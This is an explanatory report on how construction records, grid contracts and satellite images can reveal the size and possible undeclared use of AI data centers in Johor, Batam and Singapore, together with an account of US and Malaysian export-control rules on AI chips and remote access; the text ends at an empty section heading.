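# Data-center construction and power data as signs of undeclared AI computing in Southeast Asian transit hubs

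## Data centers in Johor, Batam and Singapore, and how their size is measured

A data center is a building full of computers that work for users elsewhere. Since about 2021, one of the world's largest clusters of data centers has grown up around Singapore, first in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait to the north, and more recently on Batam, an Indonesian island to the south. Many of the newer buildings hold the specialized chips, mostly Nvidia's, on which companies train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced of these chips to China, and American policymakers worry that Chinese companies get around the restrictions through Southeast Asia. Johor, Batam and Singapore are all transit hubs, meaning places that import many advanced chips and from which the chips, or the computing they provide, can reach users elsewhere.

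Outsiders can use satellite images, and grid contracts and permits where these are public, to estimate how much electricity a data center can use and so how many chips it could run, even though they cannot go inside to count them. Some of the computing in the hubs is undeclared, meaning that nobody has disclosed its existence, its chip owner or its user to the public or the relevant authorities. Whether construction and power data can expose it depends a good deal on which of those facts is missing.

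### Why the building moved out of Singapore

Singapore was the region's original hub, but it imports both water and power. Data centers were consuming 7% of the city-state's electricity when it imposed a moratorium on new ones in 2019, according to Chandler's *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom* (2025). Singapore lifted the ban in January 2022 and has rationed capacity ever since. It allocates capacity in megawatts (MW), the usual measure of a data center's size, because the available electricity limits how many machines a site can run. A pilot round in 2022 allocated 80 MW, according to Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application*, a law firm's briefing. The next round drew more than 20 proposals. *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026), a fact sheet from the Singapore Economic Development Board, reports that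 four operators provisionally received 50 MW each on 21 August 2026 and that the government will review the need for another round in 18 to 24 months.

Johor had the cheap land and plentiful electricity that Singapore lacked. In 2023 the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, began a fast-track scheme meant to cut the wait for a grid connection from more than three years to 12 months. The border is a 40-minute drive from central Singapore when traffic is light. Fiber across the border connects Johor's sites to Singapore's network, and an analyst in Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* singles out this link as a major factor in the state's rise. AMRO, the economic research office that serves Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, reports in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) that Johor's share of Malaysia's operating capacity rose from almost nothing in 2020 to around 80% in 2024.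 More than half of Johor's data centers are above 100 MW, whereas those around Kuala Lumpur are mostly below 10 MW.

The moratorium explains why this growth started but probably not its size, since most of it came after Singapore had lifted the ban. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and set off a worldwide search for places with spare land and power. AI work also tolerates distance better than most of what data centers did before. Chandler notes that every millisecond of delay hurts stock trading and online games, while training a model is one long computation that nobody is waiting on from second to second. Answering users' questions can also be done from far away. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer by a research group that tracks the largest sites, explains that a signal travels at about 200,000 km per second, so a 10,000 km trip takes some 50 milliseconds, while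 a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Beijing is roughly 4,500 km from Johor in a straight line, which a signal would cover in a little over 20 milliseconds. Users in Beijing would hardly notice that the chips were abroad, and neither would users in California, so Johor can also serve customers who have nothing to do with China.

Data centers came to Batam later, for similar reasons. The island's main data-center district, Nongsa Digital Park, is about 20 km south of Singapore, and the Indonesian government made Nongsa a special economic zone for the digital economy and tourism in June 2021, according to *BT1*, Princeton Digital Group's page for its campus there. DayOne, the Singapore-based company that runs the island's largest site, advertises direct fiber routes and access to more than 15 submarine cables, some still planned, in *Batam, Indonesia Data Center*. Batam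 also benefits from constraints on building in Johor. Nikkei Asia found that a Johor state committee was turning away new projects that wanted liquid cooling, because the first of three new water-supply facilities would not be ready until June 2027.

### What stands on the site

The computers sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat. In a modern AI building, liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to a water circuit. Large machines on the roof or beside the building then release the heat outdoors. Some are cooling towers, which evaporate water, and others are air-cooled chillers, which blow air over refrigerator coils and use much less water.

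A data center receives electricity through a substation, a fenced yard of transformers and switches that lowers the grid's high voltage. Rows of backup generators, usually diesel, supply power during an outage. Cooling equipment, generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse when seen from above, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the manual for the group's public database of sites. The chips are never visible from above, and the cooling towers don't show who owns the chips.

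### Megawatts of what

Two companies can describe the same building with different numbers of megawatts and both be right. IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers and network equipment. Facility power is IT power plus what cooling, power conversion and lighting need. The ratio between the two capacities is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness):

peak PUE = facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

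Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence of a different value. A site with 100 MW of IT power therefore needs 120 MW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.2, or 140 MW at 1.4. Mistaking the 140 MW for IT power would overestimate the power used by the site's computers by 40%.

The lower value is probably too low for sites near the equator, where cooling takes more energy. *Nxera opens multi-tenanted data centre*, from Singapore's industrial land agency JTC, presents a PUE of 1.25 as the best of any multi-tenant site in the tropical region. Singapore's second allocation round required a PUE of 1.25 or lower at full IT load, and Princeton Digital Group gives a design PUE below 1.35 for its Batam campus. About 125 to 140 MW of facility power per 100 MW of IT power seems a safer guess for the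 hubs.

The ordinary PUE that companies publish is the energy a facility consumed over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment consumed. It is usually slightly below the peak value because the hottest days need the most cooling.

Data centers also usually draw less power than their capacity. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers typically average 60–80% of capacity, so the 140 MW facility would average between 84 and 112 MW. Electricity records are also harder to interpret because operators often reserve power years before they need it. Contracted power is what an agreement reserves, connected power is what the grid connection can deliver now, and drawn power is what the site consumes. A new campus may have a large amount of contracted power, a small grid connection and almost no consumption.

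### Present capacity

*Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) reports that the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,110 MW of operating IT capacity in Johor in the first half of 2026, up from 94 MW in 2023. More than 212 MW entered service in those six months, which exceeds Singapore's whole allocation for 2026. Another 602 MW was under construction and 2,486 MW was planned.

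Other trackers' figures differ, some of them widely. *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026* (Ong, 2026) reports that the consultancy JLL counted 850 MW completed and 1,800 MW under construction in April. DC Byte's *Johor*, a market-data page, lists a "total supply" of 6,521 MW, and TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) cites a pipeline of 8,542 MW from the consultancy Knight Frank. Most of the differences seem to come from definitions. DC Byte adds live, half-built, committed and early-stage projects together. Cushman & Wakefield counts a project as under construction only if work has begun on the site and the operator has announced an opening date, which may be why its under-construction figure is a third of JLL's. Cushman & Wakefield's and JLL's figures for operating data centers are within about 30% of each other.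 Chandler's often-repeated figure of over 1,500 MW for 2024 also comes from DC Byte. It exceeds what Cushman & Wakefield found operating two years later, so it presumably included sites that had not been built yet.

*APAC Data Centre Pipeline Grew 16% in H1 on AI-Driven Demand* (Caillavet, 2025), again citing Cushman & Wakefield, reports that Singapore had about 1 GW (1,000 MW) of operating capacity in mid-2025. By that consultancy's figures, Johor, which was supposed to relieve pressure on Singapore, now has as much operating capacity as Singapore or slightly more.

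Most of the data-center capacity reported for Batam is not yet operating. *Data Center Butuh Listrik Super Jumbo* (Ahmadi, 2026), in the local newspaper Batam Pos, cites a total of about 1.47 GW of IT power from BP Batam, the Indonesian agency that manages the island's free-trade zone. That total includes operating, committed and planned capacity. Only two data centers were running at the start of October 2026, according to *Empat Data Center Kejar Operasi* (Widodo, 2026), and BP Batam hoped that two more, in the Kabil industrial area, would open before the end of the year. One of the running sites is DayOne's campus at Nongsa, whose total capacity the company gives as 72 MW. The other, Golden Digital Gateway, opened with a first phase of 5.2 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Gaw and Sinar Primera launch data center in Batam, Indonesia*. Together they have about 77 MW, roughly a nineteenth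 of BP Batam's total.

Even the 77 MW figure measures the power the buildings can support, not the power they use. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026), the database entry for the Nongsa campus, lists 33 MW of IT power in operation from May 2025 and 72 MW from April 2026. But JLL's *Batam* (2025), dated August of that year, reports only 5 MW of DayOne's capacity as operational and about 6 MW in full use across the whole park. Epoch AI dated the first two buildings from Oracle's announcement of a cloud region and from images in which they looked complete. The two accounts could both be right if the buildings were finished but did not yet have servers, which can take months to install, though JLL's figures may also have been out of date. Epoch AI's 72 MW matches DayOne's own figure, but the two are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's sources for it include a DayOne video.

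| Hub | Operating | Further capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | about 1,000 MW (mid-2025) | 200 MW provisionally allocated (August 2026) | Caillavet; EDB |
| Johor | 1,110 MW (first half of 2026) | 602 MW under construction, 2,486 MW planned | Yaacob |
| Batam | about 77 MW (October 2026) | roughly 1,390 MW committed or planned | DayOne; Data Center Dynamics; Ahmadi |

A data center in Batam can contract for more power than the grid can yet supply. On 17 April 2026 DayOne signed for 511 megavolt-amperes (MVA), the unit in which utilities size connections, to supply its second campus at Kabil in phases over 2026 and 2027. BP Batam equates this to 450 MW. *PLN Batam Siapkan Tambahan Listrik 2.070 MW* (Alfian, 2026) reported in July that the combined system of Batam and the neighboring island of Bintan could supply 880.5 MW and that demand had peaked at 756.5 MW so far that year.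 That left 124 MW to spare, so the local utility, PLN Batam, could not have served the full contract without new power plants, which it is planning. The article also lists DayOne's request as "2 x 511" MVA. This most likely means two supply lines, one backing up the other, in which case adding them would overstate DayOne's usable power by a factor of two. *PLN Batam inks electricity deal with NeutraDC Nxera* (W.Media, 2025) describes a smaller agreement for the NeutraDC Nxera campus, also at Kabil, for up to 90 MVA, to arrive gradually between 2025 and 2028.

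### Operator, chip owner and tenant

A data center can correctly be described as belonging to its operator, the owner of its chips, or a tenant. The operator runs the building and maintains its power and cooling. The chip owner owns the AI chips inside. A tenant rents either space for its own machines or computing time on someone else's. One company may fill all three roles, as Google often does, but in Johor and Batam different companies tend to fill them.

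DayOne operates the Nongsa campus. Epoch AI lists the American cloud company Oracle as the owner and estimates that the site holds Nvidia B200 and B300 chips equal to about 84,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit performance. Oracle is thus DayOne's tenant for space, but as a cloud company it also rents computing to tenants of its own, whom Epoch AI's entry does not name. A journalist who establishes that Oracle leases the buildings therefore still doesn't know whose models run on the chips.

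Deals now under way involve more parties. The Australian company Firmus Technologies plans a 360 MW AI site on Batam with Nvidia and DayOne, according to *BP Batam Sambut Investasi AI Firmus Technologies* (Putut, 2026). All three companies are open about the project, but a fourth could end up using the computing.

### What "undeclared" can mean

Large data centers are rarely hidden or unannounced. A campus of 100 MW or more takes years to build and needs cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. Smaller sites are easier to miss, and Epoch AI concedes that many of them could add up to a significant amount of computing. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be in places the group has not yet covered, so it is not necessarily secret.

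Other sites are publicly known, but outsiders don't know what chips they contain. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a campus in Johor with 473 MW of IT power, more than twice Singapore's new allocation, and an "unknown chip owner". It estimates that the campus holds 584,000 H100-equivalents, a figure inferred from the power capacity and the chips on the market at the time. About half of that figure is also a forecast. The last four buildings still had construction work at their edges in April 2026, and Epoch AI counts them as operational from October because it allowed three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity.

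At other sites, the building, the operator and perhaps even the chips are publicly known, but the tenant is not. This is usually the case in Johor. Nearly all the colocation space there, meaning space that operators let to other companies, is rented. Cushman & Wakefield put the vacancy rate at only 0.7% in the first half of 2026. Some tenants are known, including Chinese companies. For many others, the operator discloses only a "leading global tech company", as DayOne did at Nongsa, or nothing at all. This is normal in the industry. Epoch AI finds that American AI companies' deals to rent computing at American sites are often secret too. The Malaysian or US government may also know who a tenant is when the public does not, so a missing name is weak evidence of anything improper.

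These gaps raise two suspicions, which the law treats differently. One is that the chips stay in the hub and Chinese companies use them remotely. The other is that someone ships the chips on from the hub to China. In July 2025, Malaysia responded to American concern with its own export controls on high-performance US-made AI chips.

Remote use and moving chips to China would leave opposite traces. Remote use needs working data centers, so it should go along with large buildings, busy cooling equipment and high electricity consumption, just as honest use would. Chips that have left for China draw no power in Johor, so the sign that they had left would be more chip imports than the available buildings and electricity could support. A huge, busy campus is therefore, if anything, some reassurance that its chips are still there.

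## Which Chinese uses of overseas chips US and Malaysian rules restrict

Whether a Chinese company may use Nvidia's best chips outside the United States depends largely on how it gets access to them. It can have them shipped on to China, own them in a transit hub through a subsidiary, or rent computing on chips someone else owns there. US rules began to cover these routes at different times, and they did not cover ordinary renting until November 2026. The data centers that serve Chinese companies also run chips for customers with no connection to China, and until that month those chips needed no US license in Malaysia, Indonesia or Singapore.

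The US rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. BIS controls AI chips above certain performance levels, and the servers that contain them, even after they have left the United States. A company may need a license to export such chips, to reexport them from one foreign country to another, or to change their user or use within a foreign country. The regulations call this last case an in-country transfer, and it can happen even if the chips stay in place.

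Several of the restrictions depend on where a company is headquartered, not where the chips are. They cover companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of about 20 arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. A Singapore company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing counts as Chinese, and is a restricted Chinese user wherever the rules require a license for it.

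### Chips shipped on to China

Sending an advanced chip from Johor to Shenzhen is a reexport and needs a US license, just as a shipment from California would. BIS has required licenses for the most powerful chips since October 2022 and widened the range in November 2023. The requirement remains, but BIS has become readier to grant licenses for some chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to send China the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. An H200 in a Chinese data center is therefore no longer good evidence of smuggling on its own. The change does not cover the more powerful B200 and B300 chips, which Epoch AI believes are at the Nongsa campus on Batam.

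On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry began requiring a strategic trade permit for anyone who exports high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, transships them there or sends them through the country in transit. Transshipment means unloading goods in Malaysia and loading them again for another destination, while goods in transit pass through without being unloaded. The ministry relied on the catch-all clause of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. Under that clause, traders who know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse such goods must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them. The ministry said the measure would close a regulatory gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

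The permit requirement gives Malaysian officials their own grounds to stop a shipment, which is useful because BIS cannot search cargo in a Malaysian port. It does not apply to chips that stay in Malaysia, so a Chinese company can own or rent chips in Johor without a permit. Chips bound for Batam or Singapore need one only if they pass through Malaysia.

### Chips that Chinese companies own in the hubs

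Since 17 November 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. Before then, a Chinese company could get around the ban on shipments to China by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips and keep them abroad.

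In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and moved the headquarters requirement for the stronger class of chips into it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older headquarters requirement still applied.

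A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, explained that the requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule and that the non-enforcement policy never covered chips for Chinese-headquartered companies. A Chinese subsidiary buying advanced chips for a site in Johor has therefore legally needed a supplier with a license continuously since November 2023. Some suppliers may have believed otherwise for a year, and BIS acknowledges that it had received questions about the requirement.

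The BIS guidance lets "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using and servicing chips already in place until further notice, provided their activities otherwise comply with the export regulations. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* treats this as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license, and Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. Chinese-owned servers in Johor may therefore be running with BIS's tolerance even though the original sale broke the rules, or they may have been licensed all along. Outsiders usually can't check, because BIS keeps individual license applications confidential.

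### Chips that Chinese companies rent

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity remotely fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The position had an exception for military purposes. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS warned suppliers that they might need a license if they knew the chips would be used to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

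Otherwise, while most of Johor's data centers were being built, a Chinese company could rent any number of chips there as long as a non-Chinese company owned them. For example, a Chinese company needed a supplier with a US license to buy 1,000 advanced chips for a hall in Johor, but no US license was needed if it rented the same chips in that hall from a Malaysian owner.

BIS narrowed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. Such a rule binds companies at once, and BIS collects comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice and comment.

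The new requirement still formally applies to the chips rather than the rental contract. Under § 744.24 of the regulations, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the rule covers data centers anywhere in the world and changes of use after delivery. If a Johor operator bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and later uses enough of them to serve Chinese companies, it needs a license for that change even if it had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement, because companies that know of the restricted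 use cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of US content.

Computing counts as significant if its aggregate total processing performance (TPP) is above 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 8,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of the chips concerned.

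BIS's limit of 12,000,000 TPP is small compared with the capacity of a modern data center. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given each middle-tier country a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. By the same conversion, the limit is about 760 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for the Nongsa campus. A Chinese tenant that fills a whole AI building far exceeds the limit, but one with a few racks may fall below it.

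The sources are less clear about whose use an operator has to count. In the rule's summary, BIS refers to computing supplied to "companies", as does Morrison Foerster, which suggests adding all the restricted customers together. Wiley refers to supply to "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each. If four unrelated Chinese tenants each used 4,000,000 TPP, the operator would be over the limit if their use were added together and well under it if each were counted separately. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up use.

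BIS adds up capacity across linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid the limit merely by spreading Chinese customers over several buildings. Data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each supply 7,000,000 TPP to the same Chinese company are each under the limit but exceed it together. Cloud companies commonly connect their data centers in some way, so it may be hard to tell which sites to count together. A company's halls in Johor, Batam and Singapore could conceivably all count toward a single total. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

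A supplier needs a license under this section only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of the transaction. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer when someone willfully avoids the facts. BIS also expects data centers and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. A supplier that never asks who will use a 100 MW campus is taking a considerable risk. If a supplier asks and investigates but is convincingly deceived, it may not have broken the rule, even though a Chinese company ends up using the chips.

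US restrictions depend partly on what the tenant computes. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos an online shop or social network shows each user, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could cover a good deal of legitimate demand, since several of China's largest internet companies run shopping and video services. It could also be hard to enforce, because the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day.

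Data centers that were already supplying significant computing to restricted customers before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". A Chinese tenant that had moved in by October 2026 can therefore still be there in December, even if the operator has no license yet. The penalty applies to future chip supplies, presumably because BIS has little direct power over chips already in a Malaysian building. An operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips still has a strong reason to comply.

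### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS makes assertions in the new rule about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese companies remotely before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". Wiley argues that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have needed a license, citing the 2009 and 2014 positions.

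Some official statements fit Wiley's account better than a claim that renting was already illegal. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "further aligning" the protections on remote access with existing controls on physical shipments, which implies that the two had not matched before. In the press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomes the closing of "loopholes China has been exploiting for years". A loophole is usually a gap in the law, although politicians use the word loosely.

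A plausible counterargument rests on the May 2026 guidance, in which BIS requires a license when chips are *for* a Chinese-headquartered company. If a Malaysian company bought chips to fill one Chinese tenant's order, perhaps with the tenant's money, BIS could argue that the chips were for the tenant all along. The argument looks much weaker for a cloud company that bought chips for general use and happened to have Chinese customers. Ordinary commercial rentals from before 19 November 2026 were therefore probably lawful, but this is less certain where a Chinese company had in effect ordered the hardware.

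### Chips that serve everyone else

For a long time, a Malaysian company could import any number of Nvidia chips for non-Chinese customers without a US license. The AI Diffusion Rule would have changed that in May 2025, but BIS did not enforce it. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. For 30 days, a conditional clause exempts some shipments that were already on their way.

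Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license as long as the supplier reports on them. The reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Chips for Oracle's halls at Nongsa should qualify for this exemption. If DayOne, which is based in Singapore, bought those chips for itself, the supplier would need a license.

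The exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement. The worldwide data-center requirement would still apply if Oracle rented more than 12,000,000 TPP on Batam to a Chinese company for anything other than a recommender system. American ownership of the chips is therefore some evidence that they were imported lawfully, but little evidence of who may use them.

The licenses and reports should also give BIS a much better count of the new chips entering the hubs than anyone can get from satellite images. The public probably won't see that count, and it won't include the chips that arrived before November 2026.

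### Doubts about enforcement

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, criticizes BIS for not giving evidence for each of the five countries it chose. It also questions how much licensing can achieve that better enforcement of existing rules could not. Both points are reasonable, but BIS may have evidence it cannot publish, such as material from the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China.

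BIS also disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS officials now have to decide what "linked" and "significant" mean in a rule they did not draft.

Finding the users is probably the larger difficulty. A Chinese company can rent through a reseller or a newly formed Singapore company, and several contracts may separate the chip's original seller from the person who logs in. An operator can also reassign chips from a Thai customer to a Chinese one with a few commands, without any change to the building. BIS depends heavily on operators to discover and report such arrangements. To give hub governments a reason to help, BIS says it will consider import restrictions and new license requirements against countries that tolerate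 evasion. It may also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List, its export blacklist.

### When a Chinese tenant is evidence of a violation

| Use of advanced chips | From 17 November 2023 | From 13 May 2025 | From 31 May 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped from a hub to China | US license | US license; Malaysian permit too from July 2025 if the chips leave or cross Malaysia | Same | Same |
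| In a hub, owned by a Chinese company's subsidiary | US license | US license, though some suppliers were unsure | US license, as BIS confirmed; operators may keep using existing chips | US license |
| In a hub, owned by others and rented to a Chinese company | Generally no license; BIS's later statements leave this in dispute | Same, with a warning about military uses | Same | US license above 12,000,000 TPP, except for recommender systems; 90 days for existing services |
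| In a hub, serving everyone else | No license | No license | No license | US license, unless the chips are for a US-headquartered company and the supplier files reports |

If a journalist establishes in December 2026 that a Chinese company occupies a 20 MW hall in Johor, that alone is not evidence of a violation. If the company owns advanced chips that arrived after 17 November 2023, the supplier needed a license, and the journalist has to find out whether it had one. If a Malaysian company owns the chips and the rental began in 2025, the arrangement was probably lawful when it started, and the operator has until February to get a license. If the rental began in December, whether the operator needs a license depends on how much computing the Chinese company uses. A hall full of AI chips working for that company would far exceed 12,000,000 TPP, so the operator would need a license unless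 the chips run a recommender system. But the hall may be half empty or contain mostly ordinary servers. Power data can help establish how much computing is there, and successive satellite images can show roughly when the hall could have begun operating. To find out who owns the chips, the journalist will need documents or a source inside one of the companies.

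## Finding and measuring data centers in satellite images

Analysts estimate the size of an AI data center from satellite images mostly by measuring its outdoor cooling equipment. If they can identify the machines, count them and work out how much heat each can release, the total gives a rough upper limit on how much power the computers inside can draw.

Epoch AI has published the most detailed method of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a guide to reading the images and leaves the power calculations to Epoch AI. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

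### Finding a site

A large data center has usually been mentioned in public before an analyst looks for it. Epoch AI starts from news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other databases, then searches images for the exact location. It learned from *The New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, and read that some were in Madison County. In images of the county, it found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings there because they matched an Amazon data center it had already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of a Meta campus in an Ohio business park, it also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance. If images don't settle the location, Epoch AI uses AI tools to look for a document with an address.

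The first search can use free, public images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which photograph the same places every few days. Each pixel is 10 meters across, so a data hall 200 meters long spans 20 pixels. That is enough to see cleared land, new roofs and the outline of a campus, but not to count cooling units.

Epoch AI used these images to measure xAI's Colossus site in Memphis at 0.39 square km and the OpenAI-Oracle Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 3.5 square km. Both measurements roughly matched published figures. But land area is a poor guide to power. Colossus has a published capacity of about 300 MW, while the eight buildings planned at Abilene would need about 1,180 MW at Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW each. Colossus therefore has more than twice as much power capacity per square kilometer.

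Analysts need commercial images to identify equipment. The Federation of American Scientists recommends pixels of 50 cm or smaller for recognizing a site's main features, and Epoch AI prefers 30 cm or smaller for counting the fans on each cooling unit. Images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Johor covers about 19,000 square km, so imaging the whole state once would cost at least $285,000, and probably far more at the resolution needed. It makes more sense to search with free images and buy sharper ones of a few promising sites.

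This procedure favors large sites that people already talk about. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing. By September 2026 it covered 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and it now lists 96 sites. The December figure of 46% has an interval of 30% to 79%, because both the computing Epoch AI has located and the worldwide chip sales it compares this with are estimates. The database also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. A Johor building's absence from the database is therefore very weak evidence that the building has no AI chips.

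### Recognizing the equipment

Cooling towers look like rectangular blocks with a few large round fans on top. The Federation of American Scientists uses AirTrunk's campus at Iskandar Puteri in Johor, photographed in April 2025, as an example. Air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with many smaller fans, which are hard to see even at 30 cm per pixel. Backup generators are thin rectangles without fans, lined up beside the data hall, and a substation is usually a gray yard of transformers and metal frames. If a building of the right size has only trucks and loading bays around its edges, it is more likely a warehouse.

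These signs vary a lot between companies and countries. A substation beside a data hall may serve a neighboring factory instead. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, substations may be indoors, and Epoch AI finds that this is often the case in China. Some data centers have no cooling equipment that is obvious from above. Epoch AI gives the example of Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips without any visible fans outside.

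Researchers disagree about whether images can distinguish an AI data center from an ordinary one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart consider this unlikely and suggest that cooling may distinguish a data center from other industrial buildings. Epoch AI, however, uses the amount of cooling to identify AI halls. Its entry *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia where builders cleared three zones at the same time, but only two later received the cooling capacity typical of AI work.

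Epoch AI's inference from cooling seems reasonable, since AI racks give off much more heat than ordinary ones. It works best where AI and ordinary halls stand side by side, and less well for a lone building with a mixture of racks. At DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Epoch AI excluded three older buildings because of a report about which phase could support large-scale AI, so it didn't have to rely on cooling alone.

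### Dating each stage

A series of satellite images can date a building's construction more reliably than a press release. The Federation of American Scientists breaks construction into stages that an analyst can follow: site clearing, the layout of the data halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and substations, and then commissioning, when engineers test the equipment and switch it on. Free images are often enough to date the clearing and the roof.

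The guide tests this on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the visible metal framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had first promised to open the data center in the third quarter of 2025, but by April its date for the initial phase was December 2026.

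It is harder to tell when a finished building starts operating, because workers install the servers indoors. Epoch AI relies partly on rules of thumb. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the entry for a Google campus in Nebraska, dates the first building's opening to six months after its roof was complete and the second's to eight months after. For one building at Horinger, Epoch AI allowed three months after completion for installing the servers. A journalist who wants to know whether a Johor hall opened before or after 19 November 2026, when the US rule on remote access took effect, could easily misdate the opening by a few months.

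Sharp images sometimes contain more direct signs of operation. At Horinger, Epoch AI noticed colored smears on some of the cooling fans. Satellite cameras generally record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning blade leaves a colored trace. Epoch AI also saw condensed water vapor above one building's towers in March 2026 and parked cars outside another in May. The spinning fans are the best of these signs because they show that the equipment has power, although they might be running only for a test. The cars could belong to construction workers.

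### From fans to megawatts

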